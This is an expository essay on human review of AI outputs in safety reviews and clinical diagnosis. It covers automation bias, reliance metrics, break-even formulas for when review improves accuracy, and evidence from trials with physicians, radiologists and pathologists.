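A user test can measure how often safety scientists accept wrong labels, but explaining why requires looking closely at the review. Suppose a scientist opens a report about a patient who fainted after a first dose and "stayed for observation", and the seriousness tool proposes "non-serious". That label is wrong if the patient spent the night on a ward.

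### From the first look to the decision

The scientist may form her own view of the report before she looks at the AI's label, or she may look at the label first. Researchers mostly study the first case. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can make their own prediction about each case and that they consult the AI before deciding. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of reliance on AI advice. In 20 of them, participants answered first, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. At work, a scientist with a daily quota can skip the first answer, and then she has no view of her own to compare with a wrong label.

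If she sees the label first, it may also affect how she reads the report. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees, even after looking at other evidence. With "non-serious" already on the screen, she might take "stayed for observation" to mean a few hours in an emergency department.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. In the trial, 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a system built on GPT-4. Doctors who saw the system's opinion first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after revising. The trial had enough participants to detect a difference of about 10 points between the two orders, so it can't rule out a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone,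 the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better.

Anchoring could still be harmful. The system alone scored at least as well as either group, so staying close to its answer would usually have helped, but the average scores don't show what happened when the system was wrong. Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw it and fell in 8%.

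Everett and colleagues also found signs that a doctor's answer can anchor the AI system's output. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answer, and 3% of the time when it had not. A reviewer who enters her own view before asking a language model for a second opinion may therefore get a response that repeats much of what she wrote.

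Next, the scientist has to judge how far to trust the label. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. She might distrust the tool and still accept its label because she has forty reports left to read. Her trust is calibrated if it matches what the tool can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads people to reject a system that would have helped them.

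Trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for particular kinds of report. Suppose the tool labels 98% of doctors' reports correctly but only 80% of patients' own reports, which comes to 95% overall. A scientist who treats every label as 95% reliable trusts the tool far too much on patients' reports. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks specificity. They also want trust to have good resolution, meaning that a large change in the tool's capability produces a large change in trust.

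People base their trust on a system's track record, how it works and what its designers built it for. A scientist who seldom learns which labels were wrong knows little about the track record. Her general attitude to automation may also be a poor guide to her behaviour. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others caught 18.7%.

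The scientist then either searches for more evidence or stops. The hospital's letter might settle the question, but she would have to find and read it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, and proposes an explanation for both based on attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The scientist doesn't open the letter because the tool seems to have dealt with that report and other reports have no label yet.

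Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that complacency is often too easy an explanation for errors made with computer help. How a person uses that help also depends on the case, her skill and the tool's design, and some errors come from the way people reason when they are unsure. For example, suppose the scientist has read everything available on the fainting patient and is 80% sure that the case is serious, but the tool labels it non-serious. The tool correctly labels 95% of both serious and non-serious reports. Her odds are 4 to 1 that the case is serious, while the tool's label is 19 times as likely for a non-serious case as for a serious one. If their errors are independent, the combined odds are 4 to 19, so the probability that the case is serious falls to about 17%.

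If the reviewer accepts the AI's label and the case turns out to be serious, an experimenter will count this as over-reliance, even though she paid full attention and reasoned well. The hospital's letter would help her, but telling her to be more vigilant would not.

Finally, she accepts or overrides the label. If accepting takes one keystroke and overriding requires a written justification, a scientist with mild doubts will probably accept.

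### When review raises accuracy

The accuracy formula for the seriousness tool holds for any task with two possible answers. If the model's accuracy is *a*, and the reviewer overrides a share *c* of its wrong outputs and a share *o* of its correct ones (earlier *r*), the pair's accuracy is

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Without a reviewer, accuracy would be *a*. She corrects (1 − *a*)*c* of all outputs and spoils *ao*, so review raises accuracy only if

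(1 − *a*)*c* > *ao*.

Put differently, more than half of her overrides have to be right.

Suppose the model is 95% accurate and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes. In 1,000 cases the model makes 50 mistakes, and she corrects 25. If she also overrides 2% of the 950 correct outputs, she adds 19 errors, and their combined accuracy is 95.6%. If she overrides 3%, she adds an average of 28.5 errors, and accuracy falls to 94.65%, slightly below the model's alone. Her review improves accuracy only if she overrides fewer than about 2.6% of the correct outputs.

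With a better model, she has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. If she still catches half of the mistakes, the break-even point falls quickly:

| Model accuracy | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Mistakes she corrects | Highest *o* before review lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |

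A reviewer who wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs would still improve substantially on the 80% model's accuracy and slightly on the 90% model's. With the 99% model, the same reviewer would make about 50 correct outputs wrong and correct only 5 errors in every 1,000 outputs.

Raising *c* without raising *o* is hard because a more suspicious reviewer will usually override more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. If a model is 95% accurate, it produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so each percentage point added to *o* has to bring at least 19 points of *c* to keep overall accuracy from falling. A general warning to be careful is unlikely to achieve that, but better evidence about individual cases might.

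*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides numbers for the formula, from an experiment in which the AI was designed to be correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice (*o*) and 39% of the wrong advice (*c*). This made participants with the AI 63.9% accurate, 11 points worse than the AI alone. To match the AI's accuracy at the same *c*, they could have rejected at most about 13% of the correct advice.

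Accuracy rose from 61.7% in the first of the experiment's four conditions to 66.9% in the last, but participants were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted about 10 percentage points more of the correct advice and 8 points more of the wrong advice, so over-reliance rose along with accuracy.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) separate how often people follow advice from how good their decisions are. They had already argued in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that people can become more accurate by blindly following the AI more often. In the formula, a reviewer who overrides outputs at random has *c* equal to *o*. If both are 10% and the model is 95% accurate, her decisions are only 86% accurate. She could improve by overriding less, without learning anything about the cases.

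### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. Let *L* be the harm when a reviewer accepts a wrong output and *M* the harm when she overrides a correct one. Review then reduces harm only if

(1 − *a*)*cL* > *aoM*.

In the side-effect example, suppose that missing a serious case does ten times as much harm as sending a minor one to the urgent queue. Suppose also that 95% of the tool's "serious" labels and 95% of its "non-serious" labels are correct, and that the scientist catches half of the mistakes of each kind. She can then override up to 26% of the correct "non-serious" labels before her review does more harm than good, because each mistake she catches among those labels prevents a missed serious case. The limit for correct "serious" labels is only 0.26%, or about one in 380, because each one she overrides is a serious case missed.

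She should therefore be quick to override "non-serious" and very slow to override "serious". If her company set a single target override rate for both labels, it would push her to override "non-serious" too rarely or "serious" too often.

The relative harm of the two errors also changes the decision about the patient who fainted. If missing a serious case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the scientist should treat a case as serious whenever the probability that it is serious exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. Her combined estimate was 17%, so she should override the label even though it is probably correct. Her decision would usually count as under-reliance in a study that scored answers only as right or wrong.

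### How studies measure reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the output. Researchers need that first answer to calculate the switch fraction and two measures that separate good switches from bad ones. Relative AI reliance is how often a reviewer switches to the correct answer when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

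A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. A scientist and an AI tool judge the same 1,000 reports. The scientist is 90% accurate alone, and the tool is 95% accurate. If their errors are independent, both are right on 855 reports and both are wrong on 5. The tool alone is right on 95, and the scientist switches to its answer in 76 of them. She alone is right on 45, and she keeps her answer in 27 of them. She never changes an answer that matches the tool's.

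| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the tool's | 95.4% |
| Switch fraction | First answers she changed | 9.4% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong labels she accepted | 46% |
| Under-reliance | Correct labels she overrode | 2% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches when only the tool was right | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | Answers kept when only she was right | 60% |

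The scientist and the tool together are 95.8% accurate, better than either alone, so her review helps. Their agreement rate of 95.4% does not show that she is rubber-stamping the tool's output. They agreed on 86% of the reports before she saw any labels, and a perfect reviewer would agree with this tool 95% of the time.

A reviewer's rate of agreement with a model becomes informative once the company knows how accurate the model is. If she agrees with a 95% accurate model in 99% of cases, she must have accepted wrong outputs in at least 4% of cases, which is four-fifths of the model's mistakes. When agreement is lower, the same rate can occur with very different results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. The accuracy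 of the final decisions could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which outputs people reject.

Researchers also disagree about how to count the five reports that the scientist and the tool both got wrong. If over-reliance is defined using only the tool's output and the final answer, she over-relied on the tool in all five. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that nobody can infer reliance when a reviewer's first answer matches the tool's advice, because the reviewer might have given the same answer without the tool. Counting only the cases where they differed lowers the scientist's over-reliance rate from 46% to 40%. More shared mistakes would widen this gap, and two studies could report different rates for identical behaviour.

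In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies collected opinions, such as ratings of trust or confidence, but these don't necessarily show whether people rely on the right outputs. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so their rates may not apply to pathologists or safety scientists.

### Where the formula breaks down

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that most of these measures come from studies of models that predict a label. A drafted summary of a safety database might contain 40 claims. If each has a 99% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the summary has only a 67% chance of being free of errors. A reviewer who fixes one of two errors and signs the summary has neither accepted it as written nor overridden it. Researchers could apply the formula to each claim separately, but that would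 leave out missing claims and give a small error in a date the same weight as an invented death.

Numerical outputs raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 10% of the liver cells in a biopsy contain fat, the software gives 30%, and she records 25%. Researchers describe such partial changes with the weight of advice, which is the change in her estimate divided by the gap between her first estimate and the software's. Here it is 15/20, or 0.75. If the true figure is 20%, she has rejected a wrong output and ended up closer to the truth than either first estimate, but her answer is still wrong. The weight of advice cannot show this because the formula does not include the true figure.

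Even for labels, *c* and *o* are averages, and both can vary with the difficulty of the case. Suppose the tool mislabels 10 of 800 easy reports and 40 of 200 hard ones. On the easy reports, the scientist corrects 9 mistakes and wrongly changes 1 correct label. On the hard reports, she corrects 16 mistakes and wrongly changes 22 correct labels. Her review adds 2 correct labels overall, but this combines a gain of 8 on the easy reports with a loss of 6 on the hard ones. If the company set the tool to return "undecided" on the hard reports and sent her only those, as the draft Annex 22 might encourage, she would lower accuracy on the cases she was asked to judge.

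## Clinicians who accept wrong outputs

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 to see how physicians would respond to errors in AI advice. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. Half received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

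Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

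These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the drop in scores on the three with planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the misled group scored about 62% on the altered cases, 23 points below the control group. If the errors affected only the 70% who consulted ChatGPT, the drop among those physicians was about 33 points. Both figures are rough, because a physician who spots one error may trust the tool less on the next case.

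The trial was small, with 44 physicians diagnosing the same six cases. The interval for the first-choice diagnosis is about as narrow as it would be for 264 unrelated diagnoses, so it probably understates how much the result would vary with other doctors and other diseases. Physicians still accepted wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but untrained physicians might have accepted more, and the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) went on to test warnings and confidence colours in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

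### Automation bias or just wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not automation bias. If a laboratory sends doctors a false potassium result, their diagnoses will probably get worse too, but that would not show a bias towards laboratories. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers would have to show that doctors gave the software more weight than it deserved, or more than they would give another source.

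The trial could not do that. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), its protocol, states the aim of measuring automation bias, but both groups received AI advice. Two more groups would help to settle the matter:

| Advice on the same cases | What a comparison with wrong AI advice would show |
|---|---|
| Correct AI advice (the trial's control group) | How much physicians' scores depend on whether the advice is correct |
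| No advice | Whether the wrong advice does harm or merely fails to help |
| The same wrong advice, attributed to a colleague | Whether physicians defer more to software than to people |

Measuring the harm from wrong advice requires a comparison with physicians who received no advice. If physicians working alone would score 62% on the three altered cases, the wrong advice did no harm on average, and the 23-point gap arose because correct advice helped the other group. If they would score 85% alone, correct advice added nothing and the wrong advice caused the whole gap. The trial's results fit both possibilities. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* reports that Rodman and Zwaan have also argued more generally that researchers should ask whether the human–AI pair does better than human reasoning alone.

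Other studies have included an unaided comparison, and most found harm. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy to 61.7%, below their baseline, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a correct decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

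*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an even clearer contrast in a simple visual task. Participants classified samples by their proportion of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI system gave wrong recommendations for one type of sample. People who had the AI and no warning about its errors misclassified 35% of those samples, compared with 4% for people without AI. The task is far simpler than a diagnosis, so the result is weak evidence of how a specialist would weigh advice against years of training.

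In a 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice that people had written, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). This supports the objection by Zwaan and her colleagues, but it is only one experiment, and it predates ChatGPT. People who use ChatGPT may now trust a language model more or less than they trust a colleague.

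No published trial of a language model appears to include every group in the table. Separate studies suggest that wrong AI advice can make clinicians perform worse than they would alone, but it's not clear that they defer to software more than to people. For a company that relies on a reviewer to catch errors, the harm is the same either way, but the remedy may differ. Lowering a reviewer's trust in software won't help much if she would believe any plausible source she can't check.

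### Mammograms and tumour cells

Before language models, much of the evidence came from imaging. In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. They had to assign BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias and gives the results by experience:

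| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the comparison is again between correct and wrong advice, so part of each drop in accuracy may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion. Some of the 12 mammograms may also have been hard to rate whatever the advice. The researchers chose the mistakes because the AI product was fictitious, and a real system's mistakes might be more or less convincing.

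Older research partly fills that gap. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a study of computer-aided detection, earlier software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The software's incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers that they had found without it. The unaided readings show that the readers were able to find those cancers.

A newer experiment used a working model and the errors it actually made. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first made their estimates alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with the model's predictions. The model was highly accurate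 on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because the images came from different datasets.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a common method of DNA sequencing. AI help improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without AI switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI prediction. The researchers call this a negative consultation, and earlier medical studies had found it in 6% to 11% of cases.

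That 7% can't be compared directly with the mammography results because the two figures have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assisted estimates, including those where the model was right and could not have misled anyone. If every expert completed all 20 images, 7% is about 39 of 560 estimates. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model was on the wrong side of the threshold in 112 of those estimates, and the experts had been right alone in 90 of the 112. The same 39 errors would then be 43% of the cases where the model could have led an expert to give up a correct answer.

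A weakness of the experiment is that it had no second unaided reading. Pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a great deal, and someone who says 27% one day may well say 23% two weeks later without any advice. Some of the 39 switches could be this kind of variation, and without that second reading we can't tell how many.

Researchers have also studied changes of mind outside imaging. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues examined how physicians change their decisions when they have AI assistance. In the trial by Everett's group, doctors' scores fell in 8% of cases after they saw the advice. That rate is close to those in pathology and the older studies, though a lower score does not always mean that a doctor abandoned a correct diagnosis.

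Two further experiments compared results with correct and wrong advice or looked at who follows it:

- In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the software suggested it and in 40.0% when the software was wrong. The researchers also call participants significantly more confident with the software, but their p-value was 0.058, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05.
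- *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested primary care physicians and medical students on middle-ear infections, with invented advice that was 86% accurate. As the study reports, the advice improved accuracy and confidence overall. Students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong and also to ignore it when it was right.

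### How common the problem is, and how large

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies published up to May 2025. Wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that tested its effect, one of the review's most consistent findings. This result does not show how often clinicians agree with wrong outputs, which only two of the 45 studies measured directly.

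Clinicians can evidently tell some good advice from bad, but not reliably enough to catch every error. In two studies they agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with correct ones, and in others they rated wrong advice as less useful or felt less confident after seeing it.

The review included only studies with at least 30 decision-makers, so the mammography experiment, with 27 radiologists, and the pathology experiment, with 28 experts, would have been too small to qualify. It excluded 222 papers for having too few participants. The minimum makes sense for studying differences between clinicians, but it leaves out experiments in which a few specialists each judged many cases.

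An older review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human–computer interaction found that wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%, according to Ethical Psychology (2026). If clinicians would otherwise get 20 of 100 decisions wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with bad advice. Among the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, errors roughly quadrupled, from 20 to 80 in 100.

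Differences in study design could explain much of this gap. The mammography experiment compared wrong advice with correct advice, which usually gives a larger effect than comparing wrong advice with no advice. The older review combined many tasks and systems, and some of its clinicians may have been able to check the advice easily. Applying either figure to a new tool without testing would be a mistake.

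Written documents are harder to score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found better documentation but factual error rates of about 26% to 36%. They consider the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain, and the rates do not show which errors the clinicians saw and accepted.

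### Experience, time pressure, difficulty and source

Experience usually offers some protection. Two studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. This may be partly because experts follow less advice of any kind. They agreed with AI less often than non-experts in five of ten studies, while the other five found no clear relationship. An expert who ignores most advice also loses its benefits. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and biased responses from the models markedly reduced the gain.

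In the pathology experiment, experts who were more confident when working alone relied less on the model, while those who were more confident when using it relied on it more. A company that asks its reviewers how sure they are of an AI-assisted decision could therefore mistake reliance on the software for confidence in their own judgment.

Time pressure made errors larger in the pathology experiment, but not more frequent. With less time, the experts gave more weight to the model's prediction, though still slightly less than to their own first estimates. When the prediction misled them, their final estimates were further from the truth. In another study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, time limits reduced clinicians' accuracy without AI, and AI advice restored it to the level of clinicians who had no time limit. Whether AI advice is correct may therefore matter most when clinicians are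 short of time.

The difficulty of a case also affects whether clinicians accept wrong outputs. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. The same review reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable. Knowing that an output might be wrong isn't enough for a clinician to decide what to do instead if she can't check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that users defer more as outputs become harder to verify.

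Telling clinicians that advice came from a person does not consistently make them defer to it less. In the experiment by Gaube's group, it made no clear difference to the harm from wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person. For these clinicians, hiding that software wrote the advice could increase over-reliance.

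The way a system presents its advice can also affect how readily clinicians accept it. In one study from the same review, clinicians agreed more with AI that told them what to do than with AI that neutrally described the findings. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more when they saw a language model's suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially if the suggestion came with an explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies accountability as another factor that seems to affect automation bias, which is a reason to be careful with experiments in which mistakes have no consequences.

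### How well these experiments predict real care

The experiments use far more wrong outputs than a hospital would tolerate, which lowers the clinicians' average accuracy. Half the cases in the misled group of the Qazi trial had planted errors, and 30% of the suggestions for the last 40 mammograms were wrong.

Based on the mammography results, an inexperienced radiologist would be right on about 62% of mammograms if 30% of the system's suggestions were wrong, and on about 77% if only 5% were wrong and she responded to them in the same way. Suppose she would be right on 70% without help. The system would then improve her overall accuracy if it was correct more than about 84% of the time, although she would still accept most of its errors.

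She might respond differently. Frequent errors may have kept the radiologists more alert than they would be at work, so in this respect the experiments probably underestimate over-reliance in real care.

Studies that use written cases may overestimate the problem in other respects. A doctor in a hospital can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and patients often come back if the treatment does not work. A written case allows none of this. Participants also know that their mistakes will not harm anyone, so they may put less effort into checking. But they may instead check more carefully than usual, because researchers are watching them and they have only a few cases to judge.

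Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson's group, only two took place in real clinical settings and one followed how decisions changed over time. Twelve used simulated AI, only three used language models, and none gave clinicians feedback on how well they were using the system. These studies therefore can't show whether clinicians would learn to spot a tool's typical mistakes after using it for six months.

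*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes somewhat closer to practice, although the patients were simulated. A voice-based system made suggestions during the consultations, while physicians were still gathering information. The study also reports a sign of over-reliance, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to written cases.

Results from real deployments are mixed. Jackson and colleagues cite hospital studies in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own first judgement, so the AI did not change patients' outcomes. In mammography screening, however, a population-scale study cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* found that performance was worse with computer-aided detection. The score for distinguishing women with cancer from those without was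 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, where 1 is perfect. These scores do not show whether radiologists missed cancers that the software failed to mark or acted on marks that were wrong.

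## Reviewers who reject correct outputs, and the case for removing the reviewer

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by giving correct advice too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers.

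The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the model was not given, cut the average gap between their estimates and the reference answers by 4%. The predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the model's, so they were not ignoring it. Predictions that an abnormality was very unlikely improved accuracy, while uncertain predictions reduced it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

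To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. In simplified form,

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI output) + *d* × log(own odds).

If the two sources are independent, someone who weighs them correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the AI output about a quarter of its proper weight. The safety scientist in the earlier example is 80% sure that a fainting patient's report is serious, but a tool that is 95% accurate labels it non-serious. Correct weighting would lower her estimate to 17%. With the radiologists' weights, it would fall only to 61%.

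Discounting alone would only have reduced the benefit of a good model. The harm came from a second mistake, treating the AI prediction as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist has noticed a faint shadow and decided it is harmless. The model gives a 30% probability of disease because of the same shadow, and she raises her estimate although she has learned nothing new. So a reviewer can give a model too little weight overall and still be misled by it.

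Distrust does not seem to be the main reason. All the radiologists had studied 50 example predictions beforehand, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues first circulated the paper in 2023, but the model dates from 2019. It gave only probabilities, without marking the suspicious area, so a current product might be easier to use well.

About half of the radiologists did benefit from the predictions. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tried to find out which ones, using data on 140 participants from the same experiment. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who benefited.

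Yu and colleagues found no significant link between radiologists' unaided skill and their benefit from AI when they measured the two on separate cases. Measuring both on the same cases produced a strong but spurious link, in which weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more. Someone who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will tend to do better on them the second time, with or without AI. Some earlier reports that novices gain most may have the same flaw.

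The size of the model's errors mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, the radiologists' estimates improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, their estimates worsened by 17 points. A company therefore can't safely choose reviewers by their CVs, and would have to test them with the tool.

### When the model alone scores higher

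Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a larger gap between a model and the people using it. In late 2023 they gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional sources, and the rest had only conventional sources. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored both the diagnoses and the reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

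*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test whether the physicians rejected good advice. The physicians wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined theirs over several attempts, so a physician who asked GPT-4 a narrow question may never have seen the answer that scored 92%. That score also comes from only three runs on the same six cases, which clinicians had already selected and summarised. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a physician.

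GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later trials are more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians that ran into 2024, those with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about managing patients. *From Tool to Teammate*, the 2025 preprint of a trial by Everett's group, explains that the disappointing diagnostic result led the group to build a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. Doctors scored higher with it, though no higher than the system alone.

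In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. The adjusted gain was 12.3 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval of 2.7 to 22.6.

The form of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment published in 2026, found that physicians with AI advice did better overall than those without, but those who saw the model's standard output gained 5 points and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses gained 2.5, and neither gain was statistically significant. Even with better models, it remains unclear whether AI assistance helps radiologists. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis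 of AI for three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement when junior or senior radiologists had AI assistance.

### Pairs compared with the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from diagnosis to spotting fake reviews, so the paper compared results using Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations.

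| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone. Cabrera's group ran two experiments with the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate in both. People detecting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every output. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, so the pairs did better than either people or the AI alone.

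Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, but they didn't test this. Arithmetic also contributes, because under the break-even formula a reviewer has less room to help as the model improves.

Comparing a pair with its better member is a demanding test, because the pair has to beat both the reviewer and the model, and researchers learn which was better only after the experiment. Chance makes the test slightly harder. Suppose a reviewer and a model are each truly 80% accurate and judge 50 cases. If their errors are independent, the higher of their two scores will average about 83%, so a pair that is also 80% accurate will look about 3 points worse on average.

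Comparing the pair with the model alone is also the wrong test for some decisions. If the law requires a person to decide, the practical alternative to the pair is a person without AI, and the pairs did well in that comparison. But a sponsor that proposes a reviewer as a safeguard against the model's errors should have to show that the pair performs better than the model alone.

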